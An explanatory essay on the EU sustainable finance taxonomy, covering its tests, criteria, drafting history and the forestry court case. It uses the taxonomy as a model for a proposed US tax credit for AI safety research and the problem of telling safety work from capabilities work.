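# The EU sustainable finance taxonomy as a model for an official list of AI safety activities

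## What the EU taxonomy is and what an AI safety list would do

The EU taxonomy is a classification system in European Union law that lists economic activities and the criteria each must meet before a company or investment fund may count it as environmentally sustainable. *Regulation (EU) 2020/852* set up the framework and entered into force on 12 July 2020. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since added the detail through further legal acts.

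Several American advocates and legal scholars want government to reward companies for AI safety work, meaning research, testing and protective measures intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A government that pays for such work must first decide what counts, and the obvious way is to publish an official list of qualifying activities (an AI safety list). Such a list is still hypothetical, but the EU taxonomy is a similar list for the environment, which the EU has been writing and revising since 2018.

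### Why the EU wanted a single definition of green

The idea came from an expert group that the Commission set up in December 2016. In January 2018 the group called for an EU-wide classification that would settle which activities qualify as "green", starting with climate change mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air). The Commission took this up in its action plan on sustainable finance of 8 March 2018. The plan aimed to move capital towards sustainable investment, and the Commission ranked the classification as the plan's most important and urgent measure.

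Lawmakers noted in the regulation's preamble that a few member states already ran labelling schemes for green financial products, each based on its own classification, and that more seemed likely to follow. Market initiatives within individual countries added to the confusion. A company seeking money from investors in several countries would have to meet several definitions of green, and an investor might compare two funds that used different definitions. Lawmakers also worried about greenwashing, defined fairly narrowly in the regulation as gaining an unfair competitive advantage by marketing a financial product as environmentally friendly when it doesn't meet basic environmental standards.

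The regulation's legal basis is the EU's power over its internal market, and much of the preamble concerns the cost of raising money across borders. Its six environmental objectives are climate change mitigation, adaptation to climate change, the careful use and protection of fresh water and the seas, a shift to a circular economy (in which materials stay in use for longer), the prevention and control of pollution, and the protection and restoration of biodiversity and ecosystems.

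The main bodies are these:

- The Commission writes the technical screening criteria, the detailed conditions for each activity. It does so in delegated acts, a form of EU law that the legislature hands to the Commission to write.
- The Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance advised the Commission from July 2018 to July 2020 and drafted the first criteria.
- The Platform on Sustainable Finance took over as the advisory body in October 2020. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, counted 57 members and 10 observers, among them EU bodies, businesses, civil society groups and academics.
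- The European Parliament, which voters elect, passed the regulation together with the Council and can veto a delegated act but not amend it.
- The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has the same veto. Each has four months to object, and either can add two more.

The list keeps changing. The European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* dates the first climate criteria to December 2021, the addition of certain gas and nuclear activities, after a bitter dispute, to July 2022, and the criteria for the remaining four objectives to November 2023. The Commission adopted a revision on 26 November 2026. Miljö & Utveckling's *9 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda*, a Swedish trade-press roundup, reports that the revision affects all six objectives and starts on 1 January 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU taxonomy overhaul clears €1.2 trillion in green investments for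 scrutiny* says the new criteria will apply once Parliament and Council finish their scrutiny.

### Eligible, aligned and the three reported shares

Taxonomy reporting relies on two terms that are easy to confuse, "eligible" and "aligned". Regnology's *What is EU Taxonomy?*, a software vendor's guide, defines an activity as taxonomy-eligible if a delegated act describes it, whether or not it meets the taxonomy's tests. An eligible activity is taxonomy-aligned if it also meets every test: it contributes substantially to one of the six objectives, does no significant harm to the others, satisfies the technical screening criteria, and takes place in a company that respects minimum labour and human-rights safeguards.

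Suppose a company has a turnover of €100 million, of which €40 million comes from activities listed in the delegated acts. If €15 million of that €40 million comes from activities that pass all the tests, the company is 40% taxonomy-eligible and 15% taxonomy-aligned by turnover. The eligible share mostly reflects the company's line of business, so only the aligned share is evidence of how green the business is.

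An activity outside the list may be highly polluting or harmless, so neither number shows whether the remaining €60 million involves harmful activities. Lawmakers left both kinds unclassified and asked the Commission to report by the end of 2021 on what covering them would require.

Companies outside finance report the shares of their turnover, capital expenditure and operating expenditure that qualify under the taxonomy. Turnover covers what the company sells today, capital expenditure covers what it is buying and building, and operating expenditure covers its running costs. A utility that still burns coal but puts most of its investment into wind farms can therefore report a low share for turnover and a high one for capital expenditure. Banks and insurers need other measures because turnover and spending reveal little about the loans they make or the risks they insure. The Commission gave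 this reason in its disclosure rules, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris.

This duty originally fell on large companies that already had to publish non-financial information, but in February 2026 the EU adopted a directive that narrows the group. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, only companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and a net turnover above €450 million must publish sustainability reports, according to Accountancy Europe (2026), the European accountants' federation. The same thresholds apply to the taxonomy, according to WU Vienna, the city's university of economics and business. The European Parliament's summary also describes a transitional exemption for 2025 and 2026 for companies that had begun reporting and now fall out of scope.

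The companies that remain in scope have less to assess. According to Mondaq's *Omnibus Update*, a non-financial company need not assess activities that together make up less than 10% of its turnover, capital expenditure or operating expenditure. It may also skip the alignment assessment for operating expenditure if that spending is not material to its business model.

Taxonomy alignment mainly affects disclosure. A fund that promotes itself as environmentally sustainable must state what percentage of its investments is taxonomy-aligned, and a fund that makes no green claims must carry a notice that its investments do not take the EU criteria into account. Member states must use the criteria if they write rules for funds or corporate bonds that sellers market as environmentally sustainable. The European Green Bond label, a voluntary standard for bonds that finance taxonomy-aligned activities,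 has applied since December 2024, and The Brussels Times puts issuance under it at around €60 billion.

The regulation grants no tax relief. Its only operative provision on tax lets certain national tax incentive schemes that predate the regulation keep their own criteria. EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble that the classification could become a basis for "other economic and regulatory measures". But using a list to decide who gets public money extends the taxonomy's original purpose, and the AI proposals start with that use.

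### The case for an AI safety list

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a short memo from an American advocacy group, is a useful running example. It proposes a 25% tax credit for spending on AI security research and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish the findings (redacted where necessary for security) and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk as its models grow more powerful. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

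The standard economic argument is that companies do too little safety research because it benefits the public, while the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. Haykel makes this argument for the advocacy group in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, and two law professors, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, make it at length in a 2026 article, *Racing to Safety*. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making their systems more powerful as they do on safety. They also argue that a credit is politically attractive because it makes safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable, which suits a government that sees AI as a race with China and dislikes mandates.

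Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that incentives can change what companies fund, even when they could already afford to fund it themselves. He cites the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which are medicines for diseases too rare to interest the market. Drug companies had plenty of money in 1983 too, but in his account the credit changed what they spent additional money on, and hundreds of approved drugs followed. His AI example is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his figures, delivered 1% or 2%. This is one episode at one company, but it shows how weakly a voluntary pledge can bind a company.

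The advocacy group's memo does not mention the EU taxonomy, and the models in Arbel's essay are American: the orphan drug credit, energy-efficiency credits, and a national quality award. No known published proposal uses the taxonomy as a model for AI safety, so the comparison here is an inference from the taxonomy's own record.

It is reasonable to try to infer from the taxonomy what an AI safety list would contain, because the taxonomy defines qualifying activities in detail and the AI safety proposals barely define them. Americans for Responsible Innovation names eight qualifying areas: AI governance, AI security, AI safety, bias and fairness, AI alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. It defines each in a single phrase. AI alignment, for example, means "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values", which is too vague for a tax inspector to apply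 to a payroll. The group leaves the detailed definitions to the Treasury and the tax authority, much as EU lawmakers passed a framework regulation and left the details to the Commission's delegated acts.

### The work the list might cover

Five kinds of work would have a strong claim to a place on any such list.

- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Researchers try to trace which internal parts produce a given answer, partly in the hope of catching faulty or deceptive reasoning that the answer alone would not reveal.
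- Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing whether a model can do things that would be hazardous in the wrong hands or without supervision, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.
- Red-teaming means attacking one's own system. Testers try to trick a model into misbehaving or to get round its safeguards, so that the developer can repair the weakness before an outsider exploits it.
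- AI alignment training adjusts a model so that it pursues what its developers and users intend. In a common method, people compare the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer.
- Security of model weights protects the file of numbers that a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies that file can run the model, and can strip out its safeguards, so the work consists of access controls, monitoring and similar defences against theft.

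Three of these fit easily into the advocacy group's eight areas. Interpretability belongs under transparency, alignment training under AI alignment, and the protection of weights under AI security, which covers "unauthorized access". Red-teaming could go under security or safety, depending on the attack. Dangerous-capability evaluation has no area of its own and would probably have to go under governance, as risk management. That is odd, because Haykel lets a company claim the credit only if it has a public plan for such evaluation, with stated consequences if a model crosses a danger threshold. It is unclear whether the company could also claim the cost of the evaluations.

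The eight areas could also cover ordinary commercial work. "Research on effective human-AI interaction" could describe a good deal of product design, and alignment training makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and so easier to sell. This makes room for safetywashing, the counterpart of greenwashing, which means presenting work that mainly makes AI more capable as progress in safety. Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety work from capabilities work the most serious objection to a research subsidy.

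### Informing investors and paying money

How much that difficulty matters depends on whether the list is used to inform investors, as the EU taxonomy mostly is, or to release public money.

If an activity passes the tests when it should not have, a company report will overstate a percentage. This may mislead investors, but they can look at other evidence and discount or ignore the figure. In a tax credit, the same mistake pays out public money, which the government has to win an audit to recover. Fewer people can spot the mistake, too, because tax returns are confidential, while rival companies, journalists and campaigners can read a sustainability report. The advocacy group's publication rule would help somewhat, since outsiders could see the research, though not what it cost.

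The payment also gives every claimant a reason to stretch the definitions. Haykel imagines a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. At 25%, that yields $10 million. (He then treats the $10 million as income free of tax, worth about $2.1 million at the US federal corporate rate of 21%. A tax credit in the usual sense would take the full $10 million off the bill. A legislature would have to choose, and the choice changes the value of the scheme almost fivefold.)

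The rule that spending must rise each year is meant to stop companies from collecting money for what they already do, but it can increase the temptation to relabel existing work. In Haykel's example, the credit applies to all $40 million, not just to the increase. A developer that spent $40 million in both years would get nothing. If it found another $1 million of existing work that it could plausibly relabel as safety research, it would qualify on $41 million and collect $10.25 million. If the credit applied only to the increase, the same relabeling would yield $250,000.

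Arbel doubts that companies would divert a safety subsidy to capabilities research. He argues that they already spend as much on capabilities as they can use, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be economically irrational. He and Eyal-Cohen also want audits. This seems too optimistic, because a company could relabel research it already planned as safety work without an elaborate scheme or any diversion of money. The research would stay the same, the company would classify it differently in its accounts, and the public would pay a quarter of the cost of work that would have happened anyway.

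Wrong exclusions also do more harm under a credit than under the EU taxonomy. A company whose green activity is missing from the taxonomy can still describe it to investors in its own words. A credit makes research that the drafters overlooked more expensive relative to the research they listed, so companies will shift their budgets towards the list. That is a worry in a young field where, as Arbel concedes, nobody yet has the equivalent of the seat belt.

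Money might do harm even when the list is right. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023), a theoretical paper, found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but that subsidising one only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often be harmful. The paper models subsidies to developers, not credits for particular kinds of research, so it points to a risk but doesn't predict what a credit would do. Still, a credit open to every company that spends on listed work would go to somewhat careful developers as well as very careful ones.

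## The tests in the legal text

Article 3 of the EU taxonomy regulation sets four conditions for an activity to count as environmentally sustainable, or taxonomy-aligned: substantial contribution, no significant harm, minimum safeguards and compliance with the technical screening criteria. A tax inspector deciding whether a research project earns a tax credit needs tests of this kind.

An activity has to pass all four tests, so even a very large contribution to one objective cannot make up for failing another test. The wording of the law is good evidence of how its drafters meant the tests to work, but it doesn't show how companies apply them or whether they change how anyone invests.

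### Contributing substantially

For climate change mitigation, a substantial contribution means helping to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level consistent with the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Article 10 lists nine ways of doing so, including renewable energy, carbon capture, cleaner transport and stronger forests. Lawmakers set no general figure for "substantially" and left the Commission to decide how much is enough for each activity.

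The Commission at least had a goal to work back from. Governments had agreed in Paris to hold warming well below 2 °C, and scientists can estimate, with wide margins of error, what emissions that allows. Governments have agreed no such limit for the risks of AI, and it isn't clear what unit they would measure it in. If the drafters of an AI safety list copied the word "substantially", they would have much less to base a definition on.

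Climate change adaptation works differently, because an activity can qualify by making itself more resilient. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2021), usually called the Climate Delegated Act, a hospital that moves its generators above flood level may count the capital spending on the move but none of its turnover. A company whose core business is selling such protection may count its turnover as well.

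This distinction would apply to AI with little change. A developer that hardens its own chatbot against misuse resembles the hospital. It could claim the cost of the hardening but not the chatbot's revenue.

### Own performance, enabling and transitional activities

A wind farm contributes through its own performance, because it generates electricity with very low emissions. Lawmakers also included activities that help others contribute and activities that have no clean alternative yet.

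Under Article 16, an enabling activity must directly enable other activities to contribute substantially to any of the six environmental objectives. For example, a factory that makes wind turbines may have a sizeable carbon footprint, but nobody can build a wind farm without turbines. The enabling activity must also have a substantial positive environmental impact across its life cycle, and it must not lock in assets that undermine long-term environmental goals over their economic lifetime.

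The benefit depends on how customers use the product. Makers of hydrogen production equipment, for instance, had to prove how their customers would ultimately use it. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU förenklar taxonomin*, an article on the revision of November 2026, a manufacturer will only have to show that the equipment is suitable for production that meets the taxonomy's criteria. That is far easier to prove, but the taxonomy could then include equipment that customers run on coal power.

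Most AI safety research would have to qualify as an enabling activity, where the same difficulty would be worse. An interpretability method does not make a model safer until a developer uses it, and the developer might use it to make the model more capable.

The transitional route exists only for climate change mitigation. Under Article 10(2), an activity can take it if no technologically and economically feasible low-carbon alternative exists. The activity must also support the transition to a climate-neutral economy along a pathway that limits warming to 1.5 °C, including by phasing out greenhouse gas emissions, particularly those from solid fossil fuels. Three further conditions apply:

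- its emissions correspond to the best performance in its sector or industry;
- it does not hamper the development and deployment of low-carbon alternatives;
- it does not lock in carbon-intensive assets, considering their economic lifetime.

The Commission must review the criteria for transitional activities at least every three years. It must review the criteria for all other activities "regularly", with no fixed interval.

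These conditions are hard to apply. Whether a new plant hampers cleaner alternatives depends on what investors would have built without it, which nobody can observe. The regulation is also inconsistent about emissions. The preamble calls for emissions substantially below the industry average, while Article 10(2) requires the best performance. Many plants could meet the first standard but not the second. For manufacturing, the Commission followed the stricter wording and set thresholds that only the best performers in each sector can reach.

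The Commission also planned an end date for one transitional activity, shipping. It expected zero-emission ships to be ready for the market by 2030, so it planned criteria that would apply only until the end of 2025, followed by a new assessment for later years. (Gas and nuclear power were later added as transitional activities too.) Entries that expire unless renewed would suit AI safety, because today's best safeguard may look poor in two years. A review every three years would probably be too slow.

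### Doing no significant harm

A dam can generate clean electricity and still ruin a river. The harm test in Article 17 covers such cases and defines harm separately for each objective.

| Objective | An activity does significant harm if it |
|---|---|
| Climate change mitigation | leads to significant greenhouse gas emissions |
| Climate change adaptation | worsens the impact of the current or expected climate on itself, people, nature or assets |
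| Water and marine resources | is detrimental to the good status or ecological potential of bodies of water, or to the good environmental status of the sea |
| Circular economy | leads to significant inefficiency in using materials or natural resources, significantly increases waste, or involves long-term waste disposal that may cause significant and lasting harm |
| Pollution | leads to a significant increase in pollutants compared with the situation before it started |
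| Biodiversity and ecosystems | is significantly detrimental to the condition and resilience of ecosystems, or detrimental to the conservation status of habitats and species |

Some of these definitions are circular. For example, an activity does significant harm to the climate if it leads to "significant" greenhouse gas emissions. The definition for pollution uses the situation before the activity started as a baseline, while the one for greenhouse gas emissions has no baseline. An assessor must also consider the whole life cycle of the activity's products, from production through use to disposal.

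The European Commission turns these definitions into criteria for each activity. In the Climate Delegated Act, it generally wrote harm criteria only where an activity poses a risk to the relevant objective, and it built on existing EU law where it could. Adaptation is the exception, because a changing climate is likely to affect every sector. The criteria for every activity on the mitigation list therefore include identifying the climate risks it faces and dealing with them.

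Article 17 of the regulation does not weigh an activity's harms against its benefits, although the preamble's wording, that an activity should not qualify if it does more harm than good, suggests such weighing. Under Article 17, a wind farm that does significant harm to a protected habitat fails, however much carbon it saves, so no one has to convert habitat damage into tonnes of carbon dioxide. An AI safety list could use the same rule and fail any project that produced a large gain in dangerous capabilities, whatever it added to safety. The drafters would still have to decide how large a gain would disqualify a project.

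The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2025), a set of answers to companies' questions, describes the taxonomy as a transparency tool for private finance. Several EU funds also apply a "do no significant harm" principle, but the law behind each fund determines how, so the taxonomy's tests do not automatically apply to public money. The funds pay for many things with no environmental purpose, such as digitalisation, and the principle only excludes projects that would do serious environmental damage. An AI safety credit needs to do more than exclude harm, because it has to identify work that does some good. The EU's practice still suggests that a government should write a new harm test for the payment it has in mind.

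### Minimum safeguards for the company

The minimum safeguards apply to the company, whatever the activity. Under Article 18, the company must have procedures to ensure that it follows the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights and the guidelines for multinational enterprises of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. These standards include the eight core conventions of the International Labour Organisation, on matters such as forced labour and discrimination. A company without these procedures cannot have any taxonomy-aligned activities, even if it only builds wind farms.

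Article 18 concerns procedures, so its wording does not settle what happens to a company that has good procedures but violates the standards. The standards also change. The OECD updated its guidelines in June 2023, and the Commission's 2025 notice says companies must generally follow the current version.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has a similar condition in its proposed tax credit, which is open only to companies with a public policy on managing risk. A reference to the latest version of an outside standard would keep such a condition current, but it would also let whoever writes the standard change the terms of a tax break without a vote in the legislature.

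### What the criteria must look like

Technical screening criteria set out the detailed requirements for the contribution and harm tests. An activity cannot qualify if the Commission has set no criteria for it, even if the activity is green.

The Commission can frame a criterion in several ways. It can set a number, such as a limit on emissions, or require a relative improvement, such as a cut in the energy that a water system uses. It can describe in words the performance it wants, or prescribe a process, such as a climate risk assessment. Where an activity is beneficial by nature, a precise description of it is enough. The Climate Delegated Act also refers, as a guide, to the codes that European statisticians use to classify businesses, but the written description prevails.

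Article 19 lists the requirements that the Commission's criteria must meet. The criteria must be technologically neutral, meaning they should not favour one technology over another that does equally well. They must be quantitative and contain thresholds "to the extent possible". They must rest on conclusive scientific evidence and the precautionary principle, take the life cycle into account, cover all relevant activities in a sector, and be easy to use and verify. The Commission must also consider the risk of stranded assets, investments that lose their value early as the economy changes.

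Each of these is sensible, but the Commission cannot fully satisfy all of them at once. The same clause calls for both conclusive evidence and precaution, although precaution means acting against a suspected danger before the science is conclusive. The best way to reconcile them is to require strong evidence of a contribution and to apply precaution to possible harm. The preamble supports this reading, since lawmakers invoked precaution for cases where scientists cannot determine a risk with enough certainty. Doubt then counts against the activity on both tests. That makes little difference for wind turbines, whose benefits are well established, but applying the tests strictly to AI safety research would probably leave the list almost empty.

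The demand for life-cycle assessment conflicts with the demand for ease of use. To calculate a product's full emissions, a company needs data from its suppliers and a forecast of how customers will use and discard it. Lawmakers softened the first demand in the preamble, which says that criteria could require a full assessment where practicable and necessary. The Commission also made concessions, such as excusing forest holdings below 13 hectares from a climate benefit analysis.

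These concessions did not make the criteria easy to apply. The March 2025 notice followed five earlier ones, and none of the six can settle a dispute, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. In its March 2026 draft of the latest revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2026), the European Commission acknowledged that companies had significant difficulty gathering documents to prove compliance, particularly with the harm test.

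The same article makes a large exception to technological neutrality. Lawmakers barred power generation from solid fossil fuels, so a coal plant that captured nearly all its carbon could not qualify even if it met every emissions limit. Regular review can also conflict with the concern about stranded assets. A power station may run for forty years, and its owner can lose taxonomy alignment halfway through because the Commission has tightened a threshold. If the Commission leaves thresholds unchanged to protect existing owners, the criteria fall behind the technology.

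A criterion can also be too strict to use, and relaxing it can make it worthless. The taxonomy's pollution criteria had one entry for the manufacture of medicines and another for the manufacture of their active ingredients. Miljö & Utveckling reports that drug companies told the Commission that requirements on biodegradability and on replacing certain substances conflicted with the quality and medical effect of their products. The Commission judged that, without those requirements, the criteria would treat established industry practice as a substantial contribution, so it deleted both entries in the November 2026 revision. The same problem could easily arise in AI safety. If developers find a test impossible to pass and the government relaxes it until everyone passes, a tax credit would pay for what they already do.

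### Electricity and the 100-gram limit

The criteria are most precise for electricity generation. For several power sources, the Commission limited life-cycle emissions to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour (100 g CO2e/kWh), a figure the Technical Expert Group had proposed. Carbon dioxide equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases, such as methane, as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

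Suppose a hydropower plant generates 500 million kilowatt-hours a year. Its reservoir gives off methane from rotting vegetation, and the concrete in its dam caused emissions during construction. Averaged over the plant's life, these emissions come to 40,000 tonnes of CO2e a year, or 80 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the plant passes. At 55,000 tonnes a year, the figure would be 110 grams and the plant would fail.

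Wind and solar plants qualify by type, without this calculation, because their emissions are so low that measuring each site would be a waste of effort. A hydropower plant can also skip it if it has no artificial reservoir or produces more than 5 watts per square metre of reservoir. If a hydropower operator relies on the 100-gram limit instead, an independent third party must verify the emissions figure.

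The limit therefore depends on a measurement method that outsiders can check. The Commission accepts international standards for the calculation and, for hydropower, also a free tool called G-res. The International Hydropower Association, an industry body, developed G-res with a UNESCO research chair. An AI safety list would probably also have to rely on tests that the industry helped write, and industry involvement alone is no reason to reject them. But hydropower assessors can compare G-res results with gas measurements from reservoirs around the world, and AI safety has no equally direct check.

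Under the harm test, a hydropower plant on the adaptation list does significant harm to the climate only if its direct emissions reach 270 grams per kilowatt-hour. The two limits measure slightly different things, but there is clearly a wide band in which a plant neither helps the climate enough to earn the label nor harms it enough to fail under another objective. A list with a single pass mark would have to treat every activity that fails as harmful or every activity that passes as good.

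### An invented company put through the tests

Now take an invented company with a turnover of €1,000 million.

| Business | Turnover | On the list? | Passes every test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power | €300m | Yes | Yes |
| Hydropower | €200m | Yes | No, fails the harm test for water |
| Everything else | €500m | No | Not applicable |

The company is therefore 50% taxonomy-eligible and 30% taxonomy-aligned.

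The hydropower may be well within the 100-gram limit but could still fail the water criteria because its dam blocks migrating fish and the company has not taken the feasible measures to let them through. The company would then get no partial credit for the low emissions. If it built a fish pass and met the remaining water criteria, its aligned share would rise to 50% even if it sold no more power. If it lacked the procedures for the minimum safeguards, its aligned share would be zero, but its eligible share would still be 50%.

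The 30% is supposed to follow from the facts about the dam, but a company whose dam is fine for fish could get the same figure because it cannot find the documents to prove it. The legal text does not distinguish between the two cases. Under a tax credit, the missing documents would cost the company money, so it would have a strong reason to challenge the test or hire someone to produce the paperwork.

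### Activity 9.1 and research that has yet to pay off

A wind farm's benefit can be measured as soon as it starts running, but research is harder to assess because its benefit lies in the future and may never arrive. The European Commission's *Annex I of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2139* (2023) contains the climate mitigation criteria and has two entries for research. Activity 9.2 covers research into capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air. Activity 9.1, "Close to market research, development and innovation", is the general entry and the taxonomy's nearest equivalent to a test for AI safety research.

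The activity's name limits it to research that is close to market. ACT-ID's *Close to market research, development and innovation*, an entry in an online register of taxonomy activities, reproduces the activity's description. The research must concern solutions "dedicated to the reduction, avoidance or removal" of greenhouse gas emissions, and someone must have shown that these solutions can do this at least in a relevant environment, not just in a laboratory. This corresponds to level 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1, where only the basic principles have been observed, to 9, where the finished system works in real use.

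The research must serve an activity already on the list, and its results must enable that activity to meet its contribution criteria while passing the harm tests. The developer must aim to bring to market a solution that is not yet available, and must expect its life-cycle emissions to be lower than those of the best technology on sale. If existing technology already lets the activity pass, the new solution must have equal or lower emissions and a significant new advantage, such as lower cost. If the activity is transitional, its expected emissions with the new solution must be substantially below the limit it already has to meet.

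Suppose a firm runs a pilot geothermal plant and expects the commercial version to emit 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the best design on sale emits 50. Geothermal electricity is on the list with a limit of 100 grams, so the existing design already passes. The firm must therefore show that its own design has a significant new advantage, perhaps that it costs a third less to build.

How much evidence the firm needs depends on the technology's readiness level. At levels 6 and 7, the firm may make its own simplified estimate of life-cycle emissions. Where applicable, it must also show either a patent no more than ten years old or an official permit for its demonstration site, with information on the expected emissions savings. From level 8, it must calculate life-cycle emissions by a recognised method, and an independent third party must verify the result.

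Requiring less evidence when less is known makes sense, but it leaves the checks weakest where the forecast is most speculative. A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and would work, and the authority that permits a pilot plant considers local safety and planning. Neither has much reason to check a claim about future carbon savings. This is tolerable in a company report, but if a subsidy depended on the estimate, the firm making the forecast would also stand to receive the money.

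The readiness requirement also fits poorly with the economic case for a subsidy. Companies underinvest most in early research, whose benefits are distant and easy for rivals to copy. Once a technology has reached level 6, a firm has some prospect of selling it and more reason to pay for the work itself. A credit modelled on activity 9.1 would reward the later stage and leave out much basic interpretability work. Drafters could make exceptions, as the Commission did in activity 9.2, which admits research on direct air capture at lower readiness levels. But the Commission knew that a successful machine would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and could measure how much.

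Activity 9.1 works, to the extent that it does, because it relies on limits set for other activities in the annex. The Commission could ask whether research helps a power station or a steelworks meet one of those limits, so it did not have to define good research in general. An AI safety list would first need an entry for an activity such as "operating an AI model", with a limit on the risk the model may pose and an agreed way to measure it. Without such an entry, officials could judge research only by its topic, as they would have to under the eight areas in the American proposal.

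## How the criteria were drafted

The annexes set thresholds such as the 100-gram limit for electricity and the baseline for forests. Experts proposed many of them, Commission officials revised them, and governments, companies and campaigners pressed for changes during the drafting. Officials writing an AI safety list would need similar expert help and face similar pressure.

### The expert group and its consultations

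The Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance had 35 members from civil society, academia, business and finance, plus members and observers from public bodies. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), the group drew on scientific literature, existing private classifications of green investment and evidence from outside specialists.

The Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance began with the highest-emitting sectors. Its final report, *Taxonomy* (2020), gives priority to sectors responsible for 93.5% of the EU's direct greenhouse gas emissions, because improvements there would have the largest effect. The group had not yet done the technical work on many other activities.

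Two public consultations informed the proposals. The first ran from December 2018 to February 2019 and drew 257 responses on climate mitigation. Industry associations and businesses sent 51% of them and NGOs 8%. The second, later in 2019, covered 67 proposed activities and drew 830 responses containing 3,920 comments. Private individuals sent 48%, businesses outside finance 24% and financial businesses 10%.

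Some respondents wanted stricter criteria and others wanted more lenient ones. The group read the comments for technical insights but saw it as its own responsibility to set the level of ambition in line with the EU's environmental objectives. This was sensible, since the people who reply to consultations mostly have something at stake. But it also gave the experts a job that isn't purely technical, because estimates of how much carbon a forest absorbs don't determine how much better than average the forest must be to deserve a green label.

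The final report also includes a disclaimer that it gives the group's overall view and may not match each member's view on every detail. "The experts" in the disputes below therefore represented different interests and had reached a compromise, and some worked for industries the criteria would affect.

### Forest management, from proposal to court

A managed forest absorbs carbon as its trees grow and loses some when the owner cuts them down. Many forests would absorb carbon whatever the owner did, so a useful criterion has to establish how much the management adds.

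*Updated methodology & Updated Technical Screening Criteria* (2020), the annex to the final report of the Technical Expert Group on Sustainable Finance, devotes about sixty pages to forestry's contribution to climate change mitigation. It divides forestry into five activities: planting new forests, restoring damaged ones, replanting, managing existing forests and conserving them.

Member states commented on these proposals through their own expert group. Each government sent one or two representatives, who met every two or three months. The people leading the taxonomy work often came to present their progress and take questions. Governments could therefore argue their positions long before the Council had a formal say.

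Commission officials also had to assess the likely effects of the criteria. In July 2020 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, rejected the first version of this one. It complained, among other things, that the officials had not properly discussed the trade-offs and political choices, including where the criteria departed from the experts' advice. The officials responded by setting out several options for what they called "the most sensitive criteria subject to a political decision", without choosing between them. The board accepted the second version in October, with reservations. The published assessment has an annex of about five pages on the draft's major departures from the expert group's recommendations.

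The Commission published its draft criteria in November 2020 and gave the public four weeks to comment. By then the Platform on Sustainable Finance had taken over as adviser. In March 2021 the press obtained a later draft. Agence Europe's *Nine NGOs and experts threaten to leave Platform on Sustainable Finance* reports that, in a letter of 31 March, five NGOs and four experts objected to the criteria for forestry, bioenergy and fossil gas and threatened to reconsider their work on the Platform. The Commission announced the final text on 21 April and formally adopted it on 4 June.

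Under the final text, a forest owner needs a management plan that includes measures to keep the forest's ecosystems in good condition. Owners of all but the smallest holdings must also carry out a climate benefit analysis. The analysis must show that, over the 30 years after the activity begins, the forest's net balance of emissions and removals will be lower than under business as usual.

Suppose a forest under ordinary management would absorb 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over those 30 years. An owner whose plan raises the figure to 30,100 tonnes passes this comparison, although the gain is a third of one percent and depends on a forecast of what the owner would otherwise have done. A tax credit for AI safety would have the same problem.

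Robin Wood, a German environmental group, and several other organisations challenged the forestry criteria. EU law lets an NGO ask an institution to review a measure that the NGO believes breaks environmental law, and sue if the institution refuses. The groups asked the Commission for a review in February 2022, and it refused in July. The EU General Court dismissed their case in March 2026, more than four years after the request (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2026).

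The groups argued that having a plan is not the same as making a substantial contribution, and that the Commission should have demanded more than a minimal improvement on business as usual. They had suggested a fixed minimum of 0.375 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030. The Commission replied that such a figure could exclude old-growth forests and the boreal forests of the far north. That is a good argument against a single number for the whole continent, but a weaker one against the regional thresholds the groups had also proposed.

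The judges found the groups' case for numerical thresholds too vague, because the groups had not explained how the Commission could set a threshold that worked for such varied forests. They pointed out that the regulation requires numbers only "to the extent possible". They also held that avoiding deforestation and degradation counts as strengthening a forest's capacity to store carbon, so the criteria need not be limited to owners who increase that capacity.

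The Court applied a lenient standard throughout. The Commission has broad discretion on complex technical questions, and a challenger must produce enough evidence to make the Commission's assessment implausible. The ruling therefore establishes that the forestry criteria are lawful, but it is only weak evidence that they are good.

### A finished text and a veto

Members of Parliament who disliked the forestry criteria could not rewrite them, because the criteria were in a delegated act. With an ordinary EU law, the Commission proposes a text, and Parliament and the Council amend it until they agree. With a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have already given the Commission the power to set the details, so it sends them a finished text. The EU treaties allow them to object to the act or withdraw the Commission's power to make more.

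An objection also needs a lot of votes. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including absent ones. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so eight governments can block a Council objection by not supporting it.

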